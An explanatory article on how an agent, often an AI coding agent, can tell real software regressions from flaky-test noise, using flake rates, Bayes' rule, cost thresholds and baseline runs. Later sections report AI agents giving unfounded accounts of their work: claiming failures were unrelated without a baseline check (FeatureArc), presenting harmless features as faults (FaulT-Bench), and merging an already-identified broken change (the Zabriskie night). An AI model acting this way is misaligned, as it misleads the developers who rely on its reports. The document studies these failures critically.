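# Telling real regressions from measurement noise: how an agent decides whether a failing signal deserves diagnosis

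## What a failing signal can mean

In software, a *regression* is a real worsening of a system caused by a change to the system or its surroundings. For example, a page that loaded yesterday crashes today, or a query takes twice as long after an upgrade. Developers look for regressions by measuring the system again whenever they change it. Mostly they run automated tests, small programs that exercise a piece of the code and report a pass or a fail. Large projects run thousands of them on every change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Developers also run benchmarks, which time the system, and evaluations, which score a machine-learning model's answers. Any such measurement that can indicate a problem is a *signal*.

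A signal can look bad when nothing has got worse. The same test may pass once and fail once on the same code, and two timings of the same operation rarely agree to the millisecond. *Noise* is variation in measurements of something that has not changed. The *agent* is whoever has to decide whether a bad signal deserves *diagnosis*, the work of finding its cause, which usually takes far more effort than measuring again. The agent used to be a programmer and is now often an AI system that edits, runs or monitors software.

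Suppose an AI agent working on the code of an online shop rewrites a function that parses dates, which turns text such as "3 March 2026" into a value the program can calculate with. The agent then runs the shop's 2,000 tests once, and all pass except one that simulates a customer checking out. A benchmark measured the shop's response time at 100 milliseconds before the edit and 104 after it. The edit could conceivably have caused the test failure, because shops handle dates at checkout for card expiry or delivery, but nothing so far shows that it did.

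### Flake rates and base rates

A *flaky test* can both pass and fail on the same version of the code, and its *flake rate* is the probability that it fails although the code it checks is sound. Flake rates can be very low. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports that an earlier project, FlakeFlagger, ran tests 10,000 times each, and that 1,000 runs would have exposed only about 67% of the flaky ones. But the more tests a suite has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail by chance. If each of the shop's 2,000 tests failed by chance once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, a run on sound code would show at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%.

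Google's tests were much noisier than that. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of test runs had a flaky result, and estimates that a project with 1,000 tests would see about 15 fail for this reason. At that rate, the shop should expect thirty chance failures and would rarely see as few as one.

An agent that treats noise as a regression raises a *false alarm*. For example, it might discard a working date parser because a simulated payment service responded late. Treating a regression as noise is a *miss*, which could leave in place a bug that prevents customers whose cards expire in February from paying. How often each reading is correct depends on the *base rate*, the share of signals of a given kind that turn out to be real regressions.

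The words "of a given kind" matter because flaky tests can make up very different shares of failures and of changes from pass to fail. Micco found that about 84% of the changes from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test, which suggests that only around one in six marked a real breakage. That figure is rough, since a flaky test can also fail because of a real breakage. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) reports that flaky tests accounted for 73,000 of Google's 1.6 million daily test failures, or 4.56%. The two counts are from different years, but they more likely differ because they measure different things. A broken test fails on every run until someone fixes it, so it adds many failures but only one change from pass to fail. A flaky test that recovers adds another change the next time it fails. The shop's checkout test passed before and fails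 now, so Micco's figure is the closer comparison.

### Where noise comes from

Luo and colleagues read 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, and identified the cause in 161 of them. In the largest group, 45%, the test didn't wait properly for something it had started. One test in the database HBase started a server, slept for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. When the server took longer than two seconds, the test failed. Another 20% involved other concurrency problems. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, interleave slightly differently on each run, and some interleavings lead to a failure.

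The clock can also make a test fail intermittently, even when the test uses only one thread. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that saves the same content twice and compares the two outputs in full, including a line with the current time to the nearest second. The test passes if both writes happen in the same second and fails if the second changes between them. When the researchers put a two-second pause between the writes, the test failed every time, so timing was the only source of randomness.

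Tests can also interfere with one another. In a Hadoop test class, one test wrote a file that several others read. The developers assumed that this test would always run first, but the testing tool did not guarantee that. Such order dependence made up 12% of the cases that Luo and colleagues classified, but *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) cites a study of Python projects in which it accounted for 59%. A test can also interfere with its own later runs. Rafi and colleagues reproduced 125 tests that pass the first time and fail when run again in the same process, because the first run leaves something behind. If an agent checks a failure by repeating such a test in the same process, the repetition itself will make the test fail.

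A test can also fail because of the machines or network it runs on. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021), 11 of 14 practitioners blamed factors outside their control, including a faulty batch of memory sticks and test phones that might update their operating system during a run. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that 96% of their flaky tests did not depend on the platform. Their method probably explains much of the difference, since they started from code fixes, and editing a test doesn't fix faulty hardware. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,105 tests in the OpenStack family of cloud software that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. A flake rate measured on one machine or in one project may therefore not hold in another.

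The mix of causes also varies with the kind of test. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) sorts 559 reports of fixed flaky tests for the database SAP HANA by cause. Concurrency was the most common cause at 23%, but it accounted for 39% of the reports on small unit tests and only 19% of those on system tests, which talk to a running database. Timeouts accounted for 16% overall, because for part of the period developers had set each system test's time limit close to its average running time, so even a slightly slow run would fail.

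Some programs use random numbers on purpose. They normally compute these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a different seed gives a different run. Luo and colleagues mention a test that failed only when a random byte was zero. A byte has 256 possible values, so if all were equally likely, the test failed in 1 of 256 runs on average, or about 0.4%.

Language models add their own randomness. A model draws each next fragment of text from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely fragment, and at zero the output should hardly vary. Berndt and colleagues used three models to sort their reports and asked each model each question five times at temperature zero. Every model gave the same category at least four times out of five in more than 88% of cases. That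 is good agreement, but the answers varied more in the remaining cases, which made up as much as 12%. When an evaluation uses one model to answer and another to grade, both the answers and the grades can vary in this way.

### Repeatable failures that the edit did not cause

Repetition can expose the causes described so far because they vary from run to run, but it can't expose a systematic error in the measurement. Suppose each benchmark reading is the sum of the true response time, a constant error *b* and a random error *e*. Averaging *n* independent readings reduces the spread of the random error by a factor of √*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. If the shop's 100 ms figure came from a faster machine than the 104 ms figure, a thousand more readings on the slower machine will confirm the 104 ms precisely, but the agent still won't know whether its edit affected the response time.

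Tests have systematic faults too. Habchi and colleagues interviewed a developer who had worked on a project whose tests failed for about five days at the start of every month because of a mistake in handling time. An agent that reran those tests ten times on the second of the month would have got ten failures and might well have blamed its latest edit, especially if it had just edited a date parser.

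A systematic fault in a test can also hide defects. A reader commenting on Micco's post for Google (2016) recalled working at a Nokia factory in Texas in the late 1990s, where a wrongly adjusted camera on a test station let poor displays into finished phones. The station had an unusually high pass rate, but few people investigate a run of passes. This is only an anecdote, but faults in other kinds of tests can go unnoticed for the same reason.

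A failure can also be real and repeatable but not caused by the latest change. For instance, a colleague's earlier change may have already broken the code. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) examines such failures in seven Apache projects where many developers submit changes at the same time. These failures are not flaky, and many are true regressions, but looking for their cause in the latest change is wasted effort. The median time between the report of such a failure and a developer's comment calling it unrelated ranged from 2.4 to 8.4 hours, depending on the project. Those hours include lunch and sleep, so they overstate the work but not the delay.

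### Common and special causes

Manufacturers met the same problem a century ago. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, observed in *Quality Control Charts* (1926) that no manufacturer can make all units of a product identical, however carefully it defines the procedure. Humidity, temperature, worn machinery and the condition of the workers all shift the result a little. Shewhart called these chance or non-assignable causes. His *Quality Control* (1927) gave methods for using inspection data to tell whether there were also "assignable causes", particular problems an engineer could track down. His best-known tool, the control chart, plots a measurement over time between limits calculated from past measurements.

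The statistician W. Edwards Deming took up the distinction and gave it the names still in use. *Common causes* are built into a system and act on it all the time, while a *special cause* is something new. Deming wrote in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971) that variation is to be expected, and that the question is whether it comes from a common or a special cause. *Why It Matters*, a page from the health-care improvement organisation IHI, gives the example of a commute, in which red lights are a common cause of a late arrival and a car crash is a special cause.

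Deming also described two mistakes, which Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) restates: people ascribe ordinary variation to a special cause (a false alarm), or they ascribe a special cause to ordinary variation (a miss). False alarms do more harm than wasting time. NHS Education for Scotland's *Understanding variation* warns that reacting to common-cause (ordinary) variation, or "tampering", may increase it. For example, an agent that adds a special case to the date parser after every chance failure will soon have a parser full of special cases, any of which can break.

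The distinction between common and special causes only loosely matches the one between noise and regressions. A network outage on the test machines is a special cause, but the shop's code may be fine. Common causes can also do considerable harm. Micco reported that Google's engineers introduced flakiness about as fast as they removed it, so the rate stayed near 1.5%. This is common-cause variation in Deming's sense. Investigating each failure separately would leave the rate where it is, and lowering it requires changing how the company writes and runs its tests.

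### Noise relative to a question

A test may be flaky because the product has a bug. In the data warehouse Hive, some code looped through the entries of a table shared by several threads. If another thread changed the table at the wrong moment, the program threw an error, and several tests failed intermittently. The developers fixed the product by making the lines that check and copy each entry run as a single uninterrupted step, which stopped the test failures.

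Such cases are not rare. Of the 161 fixes that Luo and colleagues classified, 24% changed the code under test as well as the test, and 94% of those changes repaired a real bug, or about 23% of all the flaky tests in the sample. The share may be lower among flaky tests in general, because developers have more reason to fix a test that points to a bug. Berndt and colleagues classified only 6% of their SAP HANA reports as application defects, but they gave each report a single category, so they could have counted a race between threads in the product under concurrency instead.

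Whether a failure is noise therefore depends on what the agent wants to know. Suppose the shop's checkout test fails because two threads occasionally write to the same basket, and they did so long before anyone edited the date parser. The failure is noise when the agent is checking whether that edit broke checkout, but it is still excellent evidence that checkout doesn't work.

### What the agent can do

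The agent in the shop has several options. It can ignore both signals and merge the edit. It can merge the edit, record the failure, and watch for it in later runs. It can measure again by rerunning the checkout test a few times and benchmarking the old and new versions under the same conditions; the measurement on the old version is a *baseline run*. It can diagnose the failure by reading the log, tracing the path from checkout to the date function, and searching for an input that breaks it. It can revert the edit, which restores the old behaviour and discards the new work whether or not the edit was at fault. Or it can ask a person, who may know that this test has failed every other week since spring.

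A four-millisecond difference may deserve only a second measurement, whereas a checkout that turns away paying customers, even occasionally, could justify a day's work.

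## What each mistake costs and where to set the bar

Suppose the shop's agent would spend $20 of computing and review time diagnosing the failed checkout test, and a broken checkout would cost the shop $2,000 in lost orders before anyone else noticed. Diagnosis costs $20 whether or not the agent's edit broke anything. Ignoring the failure costs nothing if the edit is harmless and $2,000 if it isn't, so the average cost is *p* × $2,000, where *p* is the probability of a real regression. This equals the cost of diagnosis when *p* is 1%, so the agent should diagnose the failure only if *p* is above 1%.

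In general, if diagnosis costs *C* and averts a loss *L*, it is the cheaper choice on average when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

An agent that diagnosed signals exactly at the 1% bar would find nothing in 99 diagnoses out of 100 and still break even. The bar is higher for the slower benchmark if four extra milliseconds would cost the shop only $40. A $20 diagnosis then makes sense only when a real slowdown is more likely than not.

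The rule is simple because it assumes a lot. *L* is the loss that diagnosis averts, which can be much smaller than the damage a regression could do. If customers would complain within minutes and the shop would then revert the edit, diagnosing beforehand averts only those few minutes of lost orders. Diagnosis can also fail, and if the agent finds the fault only four times in five, *L* drops to $1,600 and the bar rises to 1.25%. *C* should include the value of the work the agent puts aside and any harm a mistaken fix might do.

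The rule also compares averages, which suits a business that makes hundreds of small decisions but not a business facing a loss that could close it. It treats every signal as a separate decision and offers only two options, diagnosing now or never. Finally, the agent has to estimate *p*. With a 1% bar, a rough estimate is often enough, because the agent should diagnose whether *p* is 20% or 34%.

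### From a failure to a probability

The agent can estimate *p* with Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities given new evidence. It starts with a *prior* for each explanation, which is the probability of that explanation before the evidence came in. The agent multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

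Say that 1% of edits like this one break checkout, that the test's flake rate is 2%, and that the test always fails when checkout is broken. Then

P(edit broke checkout, given a failure) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%

Out of 10,000 such edits, 100 break checkout, and all of those fail the test. Of the 9,900 harmless edits, 198 also fail by chance, so 100 of the 298 failures are real. If the agent reruns the test on those 298 edits, the 100 broken ones fail again, but only about 4 of the 198 harmless ones do. Two failures in a row therefore raise the probability that an edit broke checkout to about 96%.

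Now suppose the fault causes a failure only half the time, as a race between threads might. Of the 100 broken versions, 50 fail the first run and 25 of those pass the second. Of the 198 harmless versions that failed by chance, 194 pass the second. So of the 219 versions that fail and then pass, 25, or about 11%, have a real fault. The pass has roughly halved the probability of a real fault, but 11% is still far above the shop's bar.

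| Results so far | If the fault always shows | If it shows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Failure | 34% | 20% |
| Failure, failure | 96% | 86% |
| Failure, pass | 0% | 11% |

An agent can easily count the same evidence twice. Micco's figures for Google suggested that about 16% of changes from pass to fail marked a real breakage. An agent that starts from that figure should update only on the second run, because the 16% already reflects the first failure. A second failure is 50 times as likely if the edit broke checkout as if it didn't (100% against 2%), so it raises the odds of a real breakage from 16:84 to 800:84, a probability of about 90%.

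The 96% also depends on chance failures being independent of one another, but if the simulated payment service goes down, it may stay down for an hour. If half of all chance failures repeat on an immediate rerun, the probability after two failures in a row is only 50%. The calculation also leaves out repeatable causes unrelated to the edit. If there is a 1% chance that a colleague's change broke the test, then after two failures the edit and the colleague's change are equally likely causes, at 49% each. More reruns can't distinguish between them, but a baseline run on the code without the edit can.

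### When another measurement is worth its price

Before taking another measurement, the agent can work out how much the result would reduce the average loss from its decision. Decision theorists call this reduction the *value of information*. It is zero if the agent would make the same decision whatever the result.

Measurements are worth most when the agent is near the bar. Suppose a broken checkout always fails the test. Before the first run, the probability that the checkout is broken is 1%, which is at the bar, so diagnosing and not diagnosing both cost $20 on average. If the agent runs the test and diagnoses only after a failure, it pays $20 in 298 cases out of 10,000, an average of 60 cents, so the first run is worth $19.40. After one failure, a second run has a 65% chance of passing and saving the $20 diagnosis, so it is worth about $13. After two failures, a third run is worth 75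 cents.

If a real fault shows only half the time, a single rerun after the first failure is worth nothing, because even if the test passes, the probability of a real fault is 11% and the agent should still diagnose. Getting that probability below 1% takes five passes in a row, and a plan to make up to five reruns saves only about $2 on average, because some of the failures it dismisses will be real.

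A rerun's cost includes the delay as well as the machine time. Once the probability of a real regression is above the bar, further measurement can save at most the cost of the diagnosis, so an agent that spends $30 on reruns to avoid a $20 diagnosis loses money even if every run passes.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm wastes a diagnosis, and it does more harm if it leads to tampering. Deming devised an experiment to demonstrate that harm. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, trying to get them to stop as close to the target as possible. The marbles scatter even when the funnel doesn't move. Pyzdek's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for what to do after each drop. The best rule is to keep the funnel fixed over the target.

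Under another, seemingly more conscientious rule, the experimenter measures how far each marble landed from the target and moves the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the chance errors of successive drops, independent of one another and each with variance σ², a measure of spread. The first marble lands at *e*₁, so the experimenter moves the funnel to −*e*₁. The second lands at *e*₂ − *e*₁, so the funnel moves to −*e*₁ − (*e*₂ − *e*₁) = −*e*₂. From the second drop on, each marble lands at its own error minus the previous one. The variance of a difference between two independent errors is the sum of their variances, so the marbles scatter with variance 2σ², twice what it would be if the experimenter left the funnel alone.

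The same would happen to an agent that tuned the shop's servers after every reading. If the response time varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 ms, correcting for each deviation in full raises this to about 5.7 ms. The agent may never notice because, as Pyzdek points out, the result is still stable. Deming's two remaining rules give worse results. If the experimenter aims as far to the other side of the target as the last marble landed, the swings grow without limit. If they place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, the marbles wander away from the target. An agent does the same when it adopts each new reading as its target and tunes the system towards it.

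Correcting a process can still help. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the experiment's conditions are uncommon in industries with continuous processes, where engineers have actively adjusted processes for decades with excellent results. The doubling of variance depends on the errors being independent, but many disturbances persist. For example, a disk that is filling up slows the shop today and will slow it tomorrow. If successive errors have correlation ρ, correcting in full gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² once ρ exceeds one half. An agent therefore needs to know whether deviations tend to last before it decides whether to correct them.

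When many agents react to the same false alarm, each does its own diagnosis. Meiklejohn's *The Test Suite Was the Incident* describes a night in June 2026 when coding agents were trying to finish and merge about a dozen changes to Zabriskie, a social app for live-music fans. AI agents had also written nearly all of the app and its tests. That night, 49 of 168 CI runs failed, and change after change failed for reasons unrelated to the change itself.

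Many of the tests shared one made-up user. The setup for one test signed this user up for a show, while another test expected a show to have exactly one attendee, so the second test began to fail even though the feature it checked still worked. Later, a change to the song database clashed with the script that filled it with test data, and several unrelated changes failed their tests at once. In both cases, the tests would have failed again if rerun.

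The night used about $180 of CI quota, and Meiklejohn estimates that the agents wasted between 1.7 and 2.5 million tokens. The failed runs accounted for only about $52, roughly a dollar each. Most of this spending and token use came from repetition. An agent would patch the symptom on its own change, another change would fail for the same reason, and another agent would start from scratch. Some of this work repaired real faults in the test data, but one diagnosis of the shared data could have replaced many of the separate ones. The rule *p* > *C*/*L* treats each signal as a separate decision, an assumption that was badly wrong here because many of the failures had the same cause.

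The agents also did some damage. Shortly before three in the morning, one of them merged an attempt to speed up the tests that Meiklejohn had already identified as broken. Another change reverted it a minute later.

### What misses cost

The loss from a miss usually grows until someone notices it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes its own misses in detail in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On August 5, 2025, its systems began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version of the service, at first about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the fault worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests two days later. By then there were two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, caused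 by a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for the hardware), sometimes made a model drop the most likely next word. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, thirty days after the fault began.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble initially looked like normal variation in performance. That is plausible because even if half of all misrouted requests had got a bad answer as a result, the overall share of bad answers would have risen by only 0.4 percentage points in early August, compared with 8 points at the peak. The harm was also uneven, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. Some people therefore had a bad conversation while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at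 least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. Users' reports turned out to be essential, and Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate the bugs.

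The compiler fault behaved much like the checkout fault that appears half the time. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the suspect code there too. This is sensible under the same rule, with the effort of reverting replacing the effort of diagnosis. When reverting takes little effort and the possible loss is large, a modest probability of a fault is enough to justify it.

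Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes made in March and April. Again the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and again the company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. One change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn after that, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find its cause.

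Another change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression on any of the evaluations used. Anthropic later removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The earlier clean results were therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong, like a pass from a test that catches a fault only some of the time.

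The remaining change was a different kind of mistake. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, so the company had read the signal correctly. But it underestimated how much users would mind, and it reversed the decision after a month. In terms of the rule, the error was in *L* rather than *p*, so repeating the measurements would not have corrected it.

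Such cases also damage trust, which is hard to quantify. After the 2025 faults, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that Anthropic's reputation for serving its models reliably had taken "a notable hit". Fortune (2026) reports that several Claude Code users said they had cancelled their subscriptions during the later episode, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to complaints. A firm that counted only the harm from bad answers would have set its bar for diagnosis too high.

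These two episodes don't show how often complaints are right, because companies write postmortems about complaints that led to a real fault and seldom about ones that led nowhere.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

False alarms also make misses more likely, because people stop looking. Meiklejohn thinks people learn to distrust their tests from failures unrelated to the change under review. Some of that distrust is justified. Suppose an edit has a 0.1% chance of breaking checkout, and the test always catches a broken checkout. With a flake rate of 10%, just under 1% of failures are real. That is below the shop's bar, so the shop loses least by ignoring every failure, which makes the test useless for such edits.

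With a flake rate of 2%, about 4.8% of failures are real. Ignoring a failure costs $95 on average and diagnosing it costs $20, so the shop should look into every failure. But a developer who does so has a 38% chance of finding nothing twenty times in a row, and few people would keep looking after that. Once the developer stops, only a customer complaint would reveal that some of the failures are real.

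Making the test more reliable is therefore worth more than the diagnoses it saves. At a flake rate of 10%, the shop's best option is to ignore the test, and it loses an average of $2 per edit to broken checkouts. At 2%, it is worth diagnosing every failure, which costs about 42 cents per edit. Repairing the test would save the shop about $1,580 over 1,000 edits.

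## Checking whether the change could have caused the failure

The 34% estimate for the shop's checkout failure was based on how often similar edits break checkout and how often the test fails by chance. It didn't account for what this edit changed. An agent can improve the estimate by asking whether the edit could have caused this failure, starting with checks that take seconds.

### Dependencies and executed lines

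The first check is whether the test depends on anything that changed. Many build systems can check this without running any code, because developers declare which packages each package needs. According to a reply on the Google Testing Blog (2011), Google's system generates its dependency graph from these declarations. Bugs occasionally make the system miss a test that a change affects, but rarely enough that teams can rely on it. If no path in such a graph leads from the checkout test to the date parser, the edit is an unlikely cause.

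Finding a path is much weaker evidence, because most things in a large codebase depend on one another somehow. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) covers a month of changes at Google, in which single changes affected as many as 1.6 million test targets (a target is a test or a bundle of tests). Only 1.23% of the study's about 5.5 million targets revealed a breakage or a fix during that month.

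The length of the path gives a little more evidence. Memon and colleagues counted the dependency steps between each target and the nearest changed file. Some targets were more than 40 steps away, but those more than ten steps away hardly ever broke. In a simulation, running only the targets within ten steps saved 42% of the computing resources and missed no breakages. Those nearby targets made up 61% of the total, so learning that a test is within ten steps makes a breakage only about 1.6 times as likely (1/0.61). Learning that it is farther away makes a breakage very unlikely. Memon and colleagues warn that the ten-step figure may not hold at other companies, and the shop's code may not have any two packages that far apart.

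A finer check is whether the test executed a changed line. The checkout test might load the date module but never call the function that the agent rewrote. A coverage tool can record which lines run during a test, and *DeFlaker* (Bell, Legunsen and colleagues, 2018) used such records to classify failures without rerunning any tests. It labels a test flaky if the test newly fails without executing any changed code. On the histories of real projects, DeFlaker detected 1,874 flaky tests from 4,846 failures. It found 95.5% of the confirmed flaky tests, compared with 23% for the detector that reruns failed tests in Maven, a common build tool.

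DeFlaker's false alarm rate was 1.5%, where a false alarm means labelling a real failure as flaky. For the shop's agent, that would be a miss, which is the worse mistake. DeFlaker also can't rule out an edit as the cause when the test executed a changed line, even if the failure was pure chance. This matters most for system-level tests like the checkout test, which run more code than small unit tests and so are more likely to execute a changed line. They also tend to be flakier, according to the reply on the Google Testing Blog.

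The same check works for the slower benchmark. If none of the benchmark's requests involve a date, the new parser probably didn't add the 4 ms.

### Unlikely is not impossible

Suppose the coverage record shows that the checkout test ran none of the changed lines. Suppose also that this is true of 2% of the edits that break checkout and 80% of harmless edits. Out of 10,000 edits, 100 break checkout, and the test runs none of the changed lines for 2 of those. Of the 9,900 harmless edits, the test runs none of the changed lines for 7,920, and at the 2% flake rate it fails by chance on about 158 of them. The probability that the edit broke checkout is therefore 2 in 160, or about 1.2%.

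That is far below 34% but still just above the shop's 1% bar. If the test fails again, the probability rises to about 39%, because the test would fail a second time by chance for only about 3 of the 158 harmless edits. An agent that had set the probability to zero would be stuck there, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding*, by Dorward, Johnston and colleagues at Google (2021), makes the same point about searching for a faulty change, noting that if a change's probability ever drops to zero, "it can never recover".

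### The error and its history

The error message can be much more specific than a dependency graph. If checkout failed with "month must be between 1 and 12" inside the date function, the agent has probably found its bug. A message that the payment service took too long to respond suggests another cause, although a badly formatted expiry date could conceivably make the service hang. If 90% of chance failures are timeouts but only 5% of real breakages are, a timeout lowers the probability of a real breakage from 34% to about 3%.

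*CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing failed CI runs, prompts a model to judge whether a changed file is responsible for a failure. The model must have strong evidence and must not "speculate or infer indirect relevance". This rule is sensible for choosing which file to repair first, but it would be dangerous for dismissing failures because it excludes every indirect cause in advance.

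The agent can also look up when the failure began. If the checkout test failed with the same message last week, the edit did not cause that failure and may not have caused this one either. The edit could still have made the problem worse, for example if the test used to fail once in fifty runs and now fails once in five.

When a failure begins after an edit, the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the edit caused it. Since the last run, colleagues may also have merged changes, a library may have published an update, or a new month may have started. Failures that happen by chance also always follow some edit.

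### Hidden routes

An edit can break a test without any of the connections these checks look for. The date-parser edit could reach the checkout test in at least seven ways:

| Route | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The edit sets a default time zone in a file that checkout also reads. |
| Shared state | The parser's new tests leave an expired card in the test database. |
| Test order | A new test file changes the order of the suite, and checkout now runs after a test that empties the basket. |
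| Timing | Slower parsing delays a background job, so the page isn't ready when the test looks for it. |
| Memory | A new cache of parsed dates fills the test machine's memory. |
| Dependencies | The edit requires a newer version of a library that the payment code also uses. |
| Outside services | The new tests use up the simulated payment service's quota of requests. |

*Flakify* (2021) mentions a dataset of 422 flaky tests, almost half of which depended on test order. V8's *Flake bisect*, a guide for developers of Google's JavaScript engine, mentions failures that appear only when other tests run in parallel, such as tests that need a lot of memory. It also warns that a random seed may reproduce a problem in one version but not another. This can happen if an edit makes the program draw one extra random number, which shifts all the later ones.

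After finding a way the change could have caused the failure, the agent still has to judge how much the problem matters. A cache that fills the memory could take down the live shop, while a change in test order affects only the tests.

### Baseline runs

A baseline run can expose any of these routes, even one the agent hasn't thought of. The agent removes its edit, leaves everything else alone and runs the test again. This experiment shows what happens without the edit, while the checks that take less work only give reasons to expect a particular result.

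Suppose the checkout test has failed twice and the agent thinks its own edit and a colleague's earlier change are equally likely causes, at 49% each. If the test also fails without the agent's edit, the probability that the colleague's change is responsible rises to 98%. If it passes, the probability that the agent's edit is responsible rises to 96%.

*ANTE* (2026) includes an example of a coding agent doing this well. Near the end of a task, the agent checked the tests without its change and found 13 failures. All were network errors involving httpbin, an outside service for testing web requests, so the agent concluded that its change had introduced no new failures. The baseline supported that conclusion, but those 13 tests couldn't have detected a fault in the change while the service was down.

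One passing baseline run of a flaky test proves much less. At a flake rate of 2%, the old code passes 98% of the time, whether the edit broke checkout or the single failure with the edit was chance. The pass therefore leaves the 34% estimate unchanged. It rules out only that the test was already failing every time. A flaky test that fails by chance with an edit will usually pass when someone then runs it once on the old code, so "It fails with my change and passes without it" doesn't prove that the change caused the failure.

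The agent needs more runs, at least of the edited version. Suppose the test fails all three times with the edit and passes all three times without it. If the edit made no difference, the three failures could have fallen anywhere among the six runs. There are 20 possible arrangements, so the probability of this one is 5%. This assumes that the runs are independent, and a ten-minute outage could produce the same pattern if the agent did all the edited runs first. Alternating between the versions guards against this, which is why Google, when checking its own results, looks for the old version to pass both before and after the new one fails. Baseline runs also show how often the test fails without the edit, which helps when the agent doesn't know the flake rate.

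The baseline run has to use the code and environment from before the edit. If the edit upgraded a library and the agent restores only the source code, the baseline will still use the upgraded library. The baseline command can also crash before any test runs. This happened in a case from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), where an agent working on the testing tool pytest restored the old versions of two files and started the tests, but got only empty output. The agent restored its patch, then successfully ran the baseline again. A less careful agent might have taken the empty output to mean that the old code passed. Checking how many tests ran prevents that mistake.

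Many agents skip the experiment. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on features that evolve in stages, and 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before, usually without a baseline check. Some of those claims may have been true, but the agents had little basis for them.

### Explanations that fit anything

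An agent can also make the opposite mistake and see a connection that isn't there. A language model could use the seven hidden routes to explain how almost any edit caused almost any failure. Suppose it finds a plausible mechanism for 95% of the edits that break checkout and for 80% of the harmless edits that coincide with a failure. Then finding a mechanism, however convincing, raises the probability that the edit caused the failure from 34% to only 37%.

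*FaulT-Bench* (2026) shows how this happens in network troubleshooting. In 72 of its scenarios, a user reports a problem on a network that is working correctly. The agents generally disproved the reported symptom, but some kept probing until they found a real, harmless feature of the network and presented it as the cause. The three agents reported a fault in 24%, 16% and 11% of the runs in which they gave an answer. SADE, an agent with an extra layer of diagnostic skills, had the highest rate and also the highest score for grounding its reasoning in evidence. Its observations could be accurate even when its conclusion was wrong, so checking that an explanation cites real log lines won't catch this error.

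A model that is good at finding causes may not be good at recognising when there is none. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave language models simple tools for investigating failures in web services. The better-performing models named a true cause first in 74–87% of cases. But every case contained a fault, and the researchers had removed cases where they found no evidence of one, so a model could never score by answering that nothing was wrong.

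Agents misdiagnose failures partly because of how they test their ideas. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) studied agents that had a tool for collecting observations in support of a suspected cause. When the suspected cause was wrong, the agent kept it after 83% of calls to the tool. Yet in 84–95% of the investigations that ended with the wrong location, the agent had considered the right cause at some point.

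Language models can make this mistake even when they have the comparison data. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave three models medical data in which a treatment made no difference. In one case, the recovery rate was 40% both with and without a pill. All three models systematically inferred causes that the data did not support. The patients who didn't take the pill correspond to a baseline run, so an agent must both run the baseline and use its result to judge whether the change caused the failure.

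One remedy is to require evidence before accepting a suspected cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. One of its agents looks through recent code changes and abstains unless it finds evidence of a regression. If the person reporting the fault has suggested a cause, another agent separately looks for evidence for and against it.

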